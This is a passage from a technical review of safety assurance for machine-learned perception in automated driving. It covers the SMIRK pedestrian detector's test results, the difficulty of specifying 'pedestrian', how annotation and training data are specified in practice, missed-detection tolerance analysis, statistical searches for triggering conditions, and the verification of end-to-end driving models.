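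Even at an acceptable rate of one false braking per 500,000 km, a million cars that each drive 15,000 km a year would brake without cause 30,000 times a year. The engineers might not know in advance what would trigger any of these, because a test with no false braking gives them no new scenario to add to Area 2.

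## A pedestrian detector built under the standard

Engineers have to write requirements for braking software before they can test it on the road. This is hard when the software learns from examples, and there are few public accounts of how to do it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. SMIRK is one of the few systems whose code, data and safety case are open to anyone. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

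The project took two years. The team followed the process in a draft of ISO 21448 for the whole system. They also used AMLAS for the machine-learning component. AMLAS is a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of evidence.

### One pedestrian on an empty road

The team kept the operational design domain as small as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road through green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

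SMIRK first uses radar to detect an object and work out how soon the car would hit it. If that time is less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then check whether the result is plausible (a pedestrian should not be in mid-air, for instance), and the car brakes at full force if the overall confidence is high enough.

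The detector is YOLOv5s, a small open-source network that draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. The check for unfamiliar inputs uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small fraction of its size and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images well only if they resemble its training data, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar input. Once the check rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the approach. The check proved unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

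The check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but ghost braking as the harder one to control. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but cannot counteract braking that has already begun.

### Eight figures and five shapes

All the training and test images came from the simulator. Its catalogue of objects offered eight human figures, and the team put each of them through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. They also sent five geometric shapes across the road as examples of objects that should not trigger braking. They then divided the figures and shapes into three sets:

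| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development, for training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test, for the developers | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification, for a separate team | Woman in business clothes, boy, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

No figure appears in more than one set. This makes verification demanding, because the detector cannot pass by recognising a figure from its training. It also means that the detector learned what pedestrians look like from three adult figures.

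The team chose the shares of men (50%), women (37.5%) and children (12.5%) in the full dataset to roughly match those in fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, with more women for fairness. But the development data contain no children and nobody in work clothes.

### Test results from 2022

A separate team tested SMIRK on 208,884 verification images. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlapped on at least half of the total area they covered. A box with less overlap counted as a false positive, even if it contained a person.

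| Measure | Limit in the written requirements | Detector alone | Detector with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

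Including images with no pedestrian lowers the percentages in the first row. Among images with a pedestrian, the detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% on its own and in 98.0% with the check.

Without the check, the detector produced too many false positives. About half were pyramids, and the rest were mostly children with badly fitting boxes. The check rejected every shape, but it also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a person. As a result, SMIRK exceeded the written limit of 1% on repeated misses, which are more dangerous than isolated ones. Borg and colleagues tested this requirement against a limit of 3% instead and concluded that SMIRK had met all its requirements.

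The results by subgroup show who was in the rejected images:

| Group | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Any figure partly outside the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

SMIRK missed the boy in only 0.8% of images within 50 metres, although he looks like the worst case and Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group. In all but 294 of the images where SMIRK missed him, he was more than 80 metres away, where he filled only a few pixels and the requirements did not apply.

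The road worker is a more serious problem. The detector alone recognised him better than anyone else, but the check then rejected him in 2,546 images, presumably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. The published numbers also imply that he was less than 50 metres away in all of these images. Since the three pedestrians went through identical scenarios, each should account for about a third of the images at that range. On that assumption, SMIRK missed the road worker 8% to 9% of the time, which is above the 7% limit, even though the overall figure was 3.2%.

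Whether this would cause a collision depends partly on speed. At 70 km/h, SMIRK first examines a stationary pedestrian from about 78 metres away, where the check rejected nobody. At 40 km/h, that distance is about 44 metres, where the check sometimes rejected the road worker.

Tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. The team ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the road worker, and repeated them all with small random changes. SMIRK passed every time. If the check rejected the worker in 9% of first images, regardless of the scenario, there would still be about a 47% chance that none of the eight runs with the worker revealed the problem.

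Two of the original 25 scenarios ended in a collision. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit her at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. The test still counted as a pass because it required SMIRK only to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

These results date from 2022 and describe a small network trained on data with very little variety. A newer detector trained on more varied data would probably do better. But other systems also have trouble rejecting unfamiliar images without rejecting valid ones. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested three other methods on four image classifiers in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar photographs from one collection, the methods also rejected between 46% and 72% of the valid images. SMIRK's check rejected far fewer, but it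 only had to tell people from simple shapes.

Other researchers have since applied similar methods to different kinds of learned software. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which cites SMIRK, covers driving systems that combine vision, language and action in one model.

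### What is the specification of "pedestrian"?

SMIRK must recognise pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright pose, but its requirements do not define a pedestrian. The team used the human figures in the simulator's catalogue as the population of the domain, so in practice a pedestrian is someone who looks enough like those figures.

Salay and Czarnecki had already argued in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification covers cases that nobody has listed. For example, the rule that a pedestrian is still a pedestrian when it snows applies to every image a camera could record. A training set is a finite list of cases, and nothing guarantees that they are representative. Dangerous cases are often rare, so the list may contain too few of them, and the world may change after the engineers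 collect it.

A good score on the training set doesn't verify the software either, because training adjusts the software to fit that set. Salay and Czarnecki calculated that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 still apply.

The missing definition is hard to write. Engineers could define a pedestrian as anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture. The software would then need definitions of a leg and an arm, which are just as hard to write. The definition would also exclude a person in a wheelchair. SMIRK excludes this person too, since its developers did not design it for people who are sitting or lying on the road.

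The SMIRK team specified the data, the performance and the domain instead of the concept of a pedestrian itself. They wrote 20 requirements for the data. For instance, the images must show pedestrians from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and at any pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Salay and Czarnecki also recommend data requirements, but want engineers to combine them with the strongest partial rules they can write.

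This works fairly well for things that engineers can measure. The simulated figures move at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, so someone moving at 2.5 metres per second is a new case but lies between two familiar ones. A reviewer can also compare the data with the requirement and notice that none of the scripted figures stands still.

It works much less well for kinds of people, because there is no scale on which a road worker lies between a man in a suit and a woman in casual clothes. The requirement to include "all types of pedestrians" refers only to the types in the catalogue, so it doesn't cover any type the catalogue leaves out.

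The performance limits depend on the same choices. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points out that such limits require a well-defined, validated design domain from which to sample the data. A detection rate of 94.4% on three simulated figures is little evidence of how well the detector would work on a city street. *PCICF* (2025) found that SMIRK's data did not represent inner-city crossings well enough, because only one person crosses at a time, and extended the data to groups. SMIRK's developers never claimed that it could handle groups, but anyone who wants to use it in a city has to specify the data again.

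In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch doubt that anyone can specify the contents of the data in full detail. They suggest using the design domain to plan where and when to collect data. Recordings from real roads will then include random details that nobody thought to request. A simulator leaves these details out. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes contained only what a script put there, and that little varied apart from the clouds. Their detector learned to tell people from shapes only after they added cylinders to the training images.

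SMIRK's approach therefore mostly moves the gap from the definition of a pedestrian to the choice of data. This is still an improvement, because anyone can read a list of eight figures and notice that it includes no wheelchair user, whereas it is very hard to inspect what a trained network classifies as a pedestrian.

Sometimes engineers can avoid using the concept of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki propose using machine learning only where engineers cannot completely specify a safety requirement. They think "detect obstacles within 10 meters" can be specified, and a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. On SMIRK's empty road, a car could brake for any solid object in its path. SMIRK needs the concept of a pedestrian because its main requirement is to brake "if and only if" it is about to hit one. The check that rejected the road worker is there to meet the "only if" condition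 by preventing SMIRK from braking for other objects.

### Intended, specified and implemented behaviour

One way to picture the problem is as three overlapping circles. One contains the behaviour that people want from the system, another the behaviour that the specification requires, and the third what the finished system does. Ideally the circles would coincide. These examples show some of the ways in which they can differ:

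| Behaviour | Intended | Specified | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a woman in business clothes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Braking for a road worker | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Braking for a person lying on the road, if the detector misses them | Yes | No | No |
| Braking for a wheelchair user whom the detector happens to recognise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discarding a pedestrian's tracking history, as Uber's car did in Tempe | No | Yes | Yes |
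| Taking a pyramid for a pedestrian | No | No | Yes |

The wheelchair user in the table is safe only by luck. No requirement covers them, so nobody has to test for them, and the next software update could make them unsafe without anyone noticing.

ISO 26262 deals only with differences between the second and third circles. Work under ISO 21448 also has to produce a specification of safe behaviour, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes. But Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how to specify behaviour. Developers have to make assumptions, such as that an adult away from a crossing will wait for the car to pass, which a child might not do.

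People can also disagree about how the car should behave. In an example from Salem and colleagues, passengers may expect it to stop for pedestrians only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may expect it to slow down early. Whoever writes the specification has to settle the conflict, so it cannot match everybody's intentions. Salem and colleagues propose recording these assumptions in machine-readable form, linking each specified manoeuvre to its source, such as a traffic law. This makes it easier to find the assumption behind a bad decision, but somebody still has to recognise that it was an assumption.

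When software learns from data, it is also unclear what counts as specified behaviour. SMIRK's written requirements cover upright pedestrians of any appearance, but its training data contain only three different pedestrians.

### One missed road worker

Suppose SMIRK's car is travelling at 40 km/h and a road worker is crossing 44 metres ahead. The detector finds him, the check rejects him as unfamiliar, and the car doesn't brake. If the driver doesn't react either, the car hits the worker.

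This looks like a performance insufficiency under the written requirements. They require SMIRK to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but the autoencoder could not tell a pedestrian in unusual clothing from an object that is not a person.

It looks like an insufficiency of specification when judged by the data. Another of SMIRK's requirements is that it reject false positives that do "not resemble the training data", which makes the training data part of the specification. Nobody required those data to include work clothes. The autoencoder worked as its developers had intended and correctly flagged the image as unfamiliar.

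The numerical limits make the case harder to classify. SMIRK may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so a single miss does not violate that requirement, but a miss rate above 7% does. In this case, whether SMIRK passes depends on whether engineers calculate the rate for all pedestrians together or for road workers separately. The specification has a gap here because the requirement does not specify which calculation to use.

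The obvious remedy is to add figures in work clothes to the training data and train both networks again, but this would not settle the question either. It would seem like a technical improvement, because the wording of the requirements would stay the same. But the team would also have changed its decision about who counts as a familiar pedestrian, which is a change to the specification. In conventional software, engineers change the specification and then the code, but here the new images would change both the specification and the trained networks.

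A similar problem arises with the uncommon road sign, a standard example of an insufficient specification. Abrecht and colleagues describe a detector that fails to recognise a new kind of stop sign because its training included nothing similar. They call the missing training a "safety concern", meaning a source of a functional insufficiency, but do not say which kind of insufficiency results. If a detector learns what signs look like from examples, leaving a sign out of the data may be the same mistake as leaving it out of the specification.

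The failure to detect the road worker is best described as both kinds of insufficiency. The classification could still matter if a carmaker writes the requirements and a supplier collects the data, because each has a reason to describe the failure as the other's mistake.

### How practitioners specify training data

Interviews with engineers suggest that these problems are common in industry. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports on ten interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees came from five companies in areas such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics. Pairs of researchers sorted the interviewees' statements into themes, then discussed the themes with a group of 13 people, three of whom had also been interviewed. The sample is too small to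 establish how widespread a problem is, but the interviews give examples of the problems.

Six interviewees said that their requirements did not specify how varied or complete the data should be. One knew the data had to cover different weather conditions but asked what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Four said they had no guidelines for selecting data, which the study attributes partly to undocumented "grown data selection habits".

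Three interviewees blamed an unclear design domain. One said the domain "translates into data requirements", which is how SMIRK's developers used it. But Heyn and colleagues also found that the domain can depend on the available data. If engineers define the domain to fit the data they have, they can't use it to find out what data are missing.

Five interviewees said the safety standards their companies used did not suit machine learning. They complained mainly about ISO 26262, which gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software. One interviewee said the standard does not cover whether data are representative. A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, adds requirements specific to AI.

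The interviewees had also run into SMIRK's problem with its check. One said that getting a "second opinion" on results lowered the rate of correct detections. Another complained that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor", when it should come from both together.

More recently, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about annotation, which is labelling objects in images so that software can learn from them. One unclear case they report is whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. If the instructions do not cover this, annotators have to decide, and they may decide differently. The definition of a pedestrian then depends on the judgement of workers whom one interviewee described as poorly paid and not experts in the field.

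More detailed instructions help only up to a point. One interviewee said that instructions cannot be both concise and complete, and another said that images are "inherently ambiguous". Teams often revise the instructions after finding a gap, which leaves older and newer labels inconsistent unless someone corrects the older ones. Tight budgets make this worse. One interviewee said that correcting errors caused by saving money cost three times as much as labelling the images properly would have.

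*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) appears to be based on the same interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It lists 18 types of annotation error, including wrong labels, badly drawn boxes and missing edge cases. One interviewee was unsure whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. Another said of unknown scenarios that "we cannot write explicit guidelines for them because they are unknown".

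Practitioners compared the list to a failure modes and effects analysis and found it useful for tracing errors to their causes. But the researchers removed every type of error that came up three times or fewer, so the list is a better guide to common errors than to rare ones.

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a format for writing down annotation requirements, and *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) studies what happens in industry when teams put such work off. A standard format could make it obvious that nobody has decided whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, but it would not help with a kind of road user that nobody has thought of. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets because nobody foresaw them, so detectors would generally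 classify their riders as pedestrians.

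## Missed detections and the search for their triggers

Engineers can work out how many missed detections the rest of the car can tolerate, even if they cannot list everything a detector might miss. Krzysztof Czarnecki and Hiroshi Kuwajima do this in *STEAM & MoSAFE* for a car that should brake for a stopped vehicle. They conclude that engineers may not need to find the triggering conditions at all for perception software that learns from data, although ISO 21448 calls for finding them.

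### Why one missed frame is harmless

In their example, the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a vehicle 117.5 metres ahead, and should stop 5 metres behind it. The planning software continually calculates the deceleration it needs:

a = v² / (2(d − 5))

Here v is the car's speed and d its distance from the vehicle. If the result is below 1 m/s², the car does not brake yet and may accelerate to 15 m/s. Between 1 and 8 m/s², it brakes at the calculated rate. Above 8 m/s², the limit of its brakes, it brakes as hard as it can. If the detector never misses the vehicle, the car brakes at 1 m/s² and stops after 15 seconds.

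Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in one frame, which lasts 0.1 seconds. The car travels 1.5 metres without braking, and the deceleration it needs rises from 1 to about 1.01 m/s². The car makes up for the miss as soon as the detector finds the vehicle again. Even a lasting error can be harmless if it is small enough. A car that always braked at half the required rate would overshoot its stopping point by less than 2 metres.

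A long run of misses is dangerous because the car may run out of room to avoid a collision, and the danger depends on when the run starts. By the model's equations, the car could miss the other vehicle for almost seven seconds at the start of the approach and still avoid it by braking fully. Misses are most dangerous much later, when the car has slowed to about 9 km/h and is about 8 metres from the vehicle. If the detector loses the vehicle then, the planner treats the road as empty and the car speeds up. After 1.97 seconds, even full braking can no longer prevent a collision.

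Longer interruptions can cause worse collisions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort them by the severity classes of ISO 26262:

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 km/h | S0, no injuries |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 28 km/h | S1, light or moderate injuries |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 37 km/h | S2, severe injuries |
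| More than 3.57 s | 54 km/h | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |

The table probably overstates the injuries, because it assumes the car loses all its speed in the collision. If both vehicles have the same mass, the car loses only about half.

Misses can cause a collision even when they are not consecutive. In one example, two interruptions in braking of about two seconds each lead to a collision at 22 km/h. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same effect. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state a theorem, without printing the proof, that one interruption can always replace several and produce a faster impact. This lets them set a limit on the total time without braking, regardless of when the interruptions occur.

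### From the collision back to the detector

Czarnecki and Kuwajima work backwards through the software to turn this limit into a requirement for the detector. For each component, they look for the weakest precondition, which is the broadest set of inputs that would produce the dangerous output.

The analysis starts with the planner, which fails to brake in exactly the time steps when the tracker reports no vehicle. The tracker is the software that links detections from successive frames into a continuous record of each object. A collision therefore requires the tracker to lose the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 time steps that the approach can last.

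The tracker is harder to analyse. It keeps reporting a vehicle for several frames after the detector has lost it, so it can fill short gaps in detection but never creates new ones. If the tracker has lost the vehicle for 19 frames, the detector must have missed it in at least 19 frames. Fewer than 19 misses in 150 frames therefore cannot cause a collision in this model.

This condition is deliberately too broad. It also covers 19 isolated misses spread over the whole approach, which the tracker would bridge without loss of braking. The requirement for the detector may therefore be stricter than necessary, but it covers every dangerous pattern, provided the model is right.

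Engineers cannot reason backward past the detector, because nobody can write down which images will make a neural network miss a vehicle. They have to measure how often the dangerous pattern occurs instead.

### 16 missed frames in the model, 23 in simulation

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a complete automated driving system in a detailed simulator. The simulated car was a 2015 Lincoln MKZ with a lidar-based detector. After they adjusted the model to match this car, including its reaction time, the model predicted that 7 missed frames would be safe. If the detector had already found the vehicle once, the tracker could bridge another 9, which raised the limit to 16.

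They then intercepted the messages from the detector to the tracker and deleted 23 to 27 consecutive detections at the worst moment according to the model. They ran each setting 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed detections, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. Together, the 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer.

The model was conservative mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever the tracker lost the other vehicle. In the simulation, the car accelerated more slowly, so it had more room left when the other vehicle reappeared.

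The car normally stopped within 56 frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore propose limiting the probability that the detector misses the vehicle in 24 or more of any 56 consecutive frames. This limit has weaker support than the 16 frames because it comes from the simulation. None of the 100 runs with 23 missed frames ended in a collision, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%.

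A requirement of this kind can distinguish detectors that an average miss rate would rank in the wrong order. Suppose one detector misses the vehicle in 10% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. It would produce 24 misses in 56 frames less than once in five billion approaches. Another detector misses only 1% of frames, but all its misses occur in one approach in a hundred, in which it never finds the vehicle and causes a collision.

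Czarnecki and Kuwajima also used the method to model a slower vehicle merging in front of the car, a vehicle ahead braking hard, and a failure to give way at a junction with stop signs, but they did not model steering errors.

### Does anyone have to name the trigger?

Under ISO 21448, engineers should identify the triggering conditions that activate a system's weaknesses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima object that this may be neither feasible nor necessary for a learned detector.

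Finding the trigger of a missed detection may not be feasible, because a detector can miss an object due to its surroundings, image noise, or an overall look of the scene that nobody can describe. To prove that a condition caused a miss, engineers might need a second image that differs only in that condition. They can add artificial fog to a set of recordings and compare the miss rates, but they cannot do this for every condition. Research on explaining the decisions of neural networks had not produced methods that helped enough in practice.

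Nor may it be necessary, because the risk depends on how often the dangerous pattern occurs, whatever causes it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose dividing the expected conditions into partitions, such as combinations of vehicle type, road layout and weather. Engineers estimate the probability of the dangerous pattern in each partition, multiply it by how often the car meets those conditions, and add up the results. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

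| Weather | Approaches to stopped vehicles per 1,000 km | Chance of a dangerous pattern per approach | Dangerous patterns per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 | 1 in 10 million | 9 |
| Rain | 9 | 1 in 1 million | 9 |
| Fog | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The total is 118 per billion km, or about one per 8.5 million km, and fog accounts for 85% of it. The engineers would know to concentrate on fog even without knowing why the detector fails in it.

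The figures in the third column would take a lot of driving to establish. To show at 95% confidence that the chance of a dangerous pattern in clear weather is below 1 in 10 million, engineers would need about 30 million approaches without one. At 90 approaches per 1,000 km, that is about 330 million km. Czarnecki and Kuwajima allow synthetic data as a supplement, but the engineers would then have to show that the detector makes the same mistakes on synthetic images as on real ones.

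Averages can also hide risks within each partition. A detector might work almost perfectly in clear weather but always miss one kind of trailer. People who often encounter such trailers may then face an unreasonable risk, which ISO 21448 does not allow in known scenarios even if the average risk is low. But engineers cannot check for that risk until they find out which kind of trailer the detector misses.

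### A statistical search for triggers

Engineers at Bosch have tried to find triggering conditions that their experts had overlooked. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021), Adee, Gansch and colleagues used recordings from a car with four roof-mounted lidars and a neural network that detected vehicles. Their method starts from cases in which the detector behaved unexpectedly, rather than from a catalogue written in advance.

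Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which conditions influence others. In it, the weather affects the road surface and the light, both of which affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (one object hiding another) and truncation (part of an object lying outside the sensor's field of view) all influence whether the detector misses a vehicle. The team used 80% of the data to calculate the strength of each influence, such as how often the detector misses a largely hidden vehicle.

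They then looked for surprising results in the remaining 20% of the data. A result counted as surprising if the network gave it a probability as low as the rarest 5% of results in the first part of the data. For example, missing a vehicle in full view might be surprising. If more than 5% of the results in a scene were surprising, the method flagged the scene and the experts examined it. When they suspected a new condition, they added it to the network and repeated the test. If the method now flagged fewer scenes, the new condition helped explain the results.

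On average, the method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. The experts suggested a new condition for 33 of the scenes flagged for unexpected misses or detections and had no explanation for 29. They most often suggested traffic density and vehicle dimensions, each in 20 scenes. They suspected cars loaded on a trailer in five scenes. In eight, they suspected a labeling mistake, which would be a problem with the data rather than the detector.

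Adee and colleagues could test only conditions for which they already had labels:

| Change to the network | Change in the number of flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Type of road (highway or urban) affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
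| Whether a vehicle is parked, stopped or moving affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The type of road remained inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from urban roads.

The study shows that a statistical search can improve on the experts' first attempt, but it found less than its title suggests. Traffic density was missing from the original network, but the researchers had already mentioned it in their introduction as a possible influence on lidar, and it is a very general condition. Confirming the team's suspicion about the cars on a trailer would have been more useful, but they could not test it without labels.

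A fall in the number of flagged scenes does not prove a cause either. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a missing condition might account for the effect of traffic density. The 29 unexplained scenes give some support to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, although Adee and colleagues note that such scenes may contain triggers the experts failed to recognise. Some may also be chance results. All 29 would still count in an estimate of how often misses occur.

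### What engineers can do with a named trigger

Knowing the trigger helps engineers choose a remedy. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis based on the same lidar data, suggests adding software that recognises occlusion, so that the car can predict when it is likely to miss vehicles. For rain, it suggests a weather sensor. From a high miss rate alone, engineers would know that the detector needed improvement, but not which of these to add.

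The maker can also restrict the function. Adee proposes switching it off in heavy rain or when other objects hide too much of the traffic. The car needs the extra sensing for this as well. Partitions can also support restrictions, but only by the conditions engineers chose to divide them by. If the real trigger is spray from lorries, a maker who knows only the rate for "rain" may have to switch the function off on many wet roads where it would have been safe.

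Knowing the trigger is most useful when conditions change. Suppose a detector produces a dangerous run of misses only when approaching car transporters, in one in 1,000 approaches. If 1% of stopped vehicles are transporters, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000 approaches to stopped vehicles. Near a car factory, where 20% of them might be transporters, it would be 1 in 5,000. Engineers who know the trigger can calculate the new rate from a traffic count, while those who know only the overall rate have to repeat the test near the factory and may not realize they need to.

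Adee shows how a measured rate can be misleading even for the data it came from. In one area beside the car, the detector missed 79% of largely hidden vehicles. But traffic density affects both how often vehicles are hidden and how often the detector misses them, so the 79% partly reflects the traffic in which the hidden vehicles happened to appear. To remove the effect of traffic density, Adee calculated the miss rate at each density and averaged the results, weighted by how common each density was overall. The corrected rate was 95%. With an acceptance limit of 80%, the detector would have passed on the uncorrected rate and failed on the corrected one. An 80% limit would be far too lenient for most purposes, but the same error could occur with a stricter one.

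The correction depends on how accurately the network's arrows represent causes. If traffic density is a proxy for another cause, the 95% could also be wrong. An overall rate does not depend on a correct account of causes, as long as the car keeps driving in the conditions in which engineers measured the rate.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing the triggers can help with repairs and strengthen a safety case, but they deny that this knowledge is needed to show that the risk is low enough. They seem right about this, provided that the test data match the roads and each partition is uniform enough to rule out concentrated risks. But if a detector fails the test, or the maker wants to sell the car in another country, somebody will have to look for the triggers.

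### Driving models without a detector output

Both approaches assume that engineers can tell when the detector has missed something. This becomes difficult in end-to-end driving, where engineers train the software as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu et al., 2025) distinguishes monolithic models, which are a single network, from modular ones, whose separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning are trained together. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) reports that most deployed systems still consist of conventional modules, while companies such as Tesla and Wayve are moving to modular end-to-end designs.

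Under the braking study's assumptions, an interruption of 1.97 seconds at the worst moment leads to a collision, whatever software the car uses. But Czarnecki and Kuwajima write that their backward reasoning does not work for systems made up mainly of neural networks, even modular ones. The parts of such a system may exchange long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person, so engineers cannot specify how many errors those numbers may contain. Additional software can translate some of the numbers into objects and positions, but the translation is incomplete.

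Engineers can still measure how often the whole car fails to brake in each partition. However, they get only one outcome per approach, compared with one result per frame when testing a detector, and dangerous outcomes are much rarer than missed frames. They also have to test the complete system each time, often in simulation, because the car's driving affects what its sensors record next. In the statistical search for triggers, engineers could replace "missed vehicle" with "braked too late" in the Bayesian network, but they would again have far fewer cases to learn from.

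Some end-to-end models do produce readable intermediate results. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes models that learn perception tasks alongside driving. Training minimises a combined error:

L = L(perception) + β L(planning)

where β sets how much the planning error counts. Such a model may output a list of detected vehicles, and engineers can count the ones it misses. But the count is useful only if the driving depends on the list. The model might omit a stopped vehicle from the list and brake anyway, or include the vehicle and fail to brake.

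Research on the causes of these models' decisions suggests that the concern is realistic. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that the weather, the road layout and biases in data collection can influence both what a model perceives and the path it should learn to plan. A model that imitates human drivers may therefore learn to respond to the surroundings instead of the object. For example, if stopped vehicles in its training data were mostly at junctions, it might learn to brake for junctions. The mixed effects of traffic and occlusion in the lidar data are the same problem. A written explanation from the model would not necessarily expose it, because the reasons a vision-language model gives for its driving may be disconnected from the process that generates the driving, as *CausalVAD* (2026) notes.

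One way to keep the idea of a triggering condition is to define it without referring to the system's internals. Hodge and colleagues count a simulated scenario as a triggering condition if the system violates a safety constraint in it, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. This definition works for any driving model. But the trigger is then the whole scenario, so finding one does little to help engineers choose a repair or predict how the system will behave in other scenarios.

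Kou and colleagues look for causes of hazards inside modular end-to-end models and in their development. They apply STPA, the control-based hazard analysis, to every stage from data collection to deployment, using a Level 3 highway system as an example. This lets them trace a hazard to situations missing from the training environment or to a badly chosen training objective. However, the method requires a model with recognisable parts, and it identifies possible causes without measuring whether they affect the driving.

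Mathematical verification can go further for conditions that engineers already suspect. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small networks to steer a simulated car directly from camera images, on a highway and on an urban main road. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. They had no detections to count, so they set a limit on the steering error. If the car travels at speed v and the distance between its axles is L, a steering error δ that lasts for time T moves it sideways by about

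y = v²T²δ / 2L

The car had 0.67 metres of room on each side and travelled at 32 km/h. With T set at 1.85 seconds, the largest tolerable error was about 0.8 degrees. As with missed frames, a brief error does little harm. When Ghalan and colleagues judged the networks by their worst frame, they rejected some that drove without trouble, so they used the average error along the route instead.

They then blended each clear image with an image of the same place in fog, at night or in low sun. A verification program calculated limits on the steering error for every strength of the blend, including untested ones. On the urban road, the program covered 133 positions in a few minutes. Testing just ten strengths at each position, in every combination, would have required 10¹³³ tests.

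For the network trained only in clear conditions, the largest average error on the urban road occurred at 41% of full fog and 60% of full low sun. At full strength, the calculated errors were within the limit. As with the road sign that made a car brake only on the sharper of two bends, testing only the extremes would have missed the worst case. Yet in simulated drives at full fog and full low sun, this network left its lane on every lap. The intermediate peaks do not explain these failures. Errors to the left and right may have cancelled out in the average, even though each was large enough to matter on its own bend. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

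With this method, engineers can find the strength at which a named condition becomes dangerous, which they cannot learn from a missed-frame count or an overall rate. But they have to choose the condition and be able to represent it. Ghalan and colleagues had to leave out rain, because the simulator draws it partly at random and no single blend of two images could reproduce it. The method also requires more computation as networks grow, and the largest network they verified had about 100,000 artificial neurons and only steered.

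## Hazards found after release in Waymo's robotaxis

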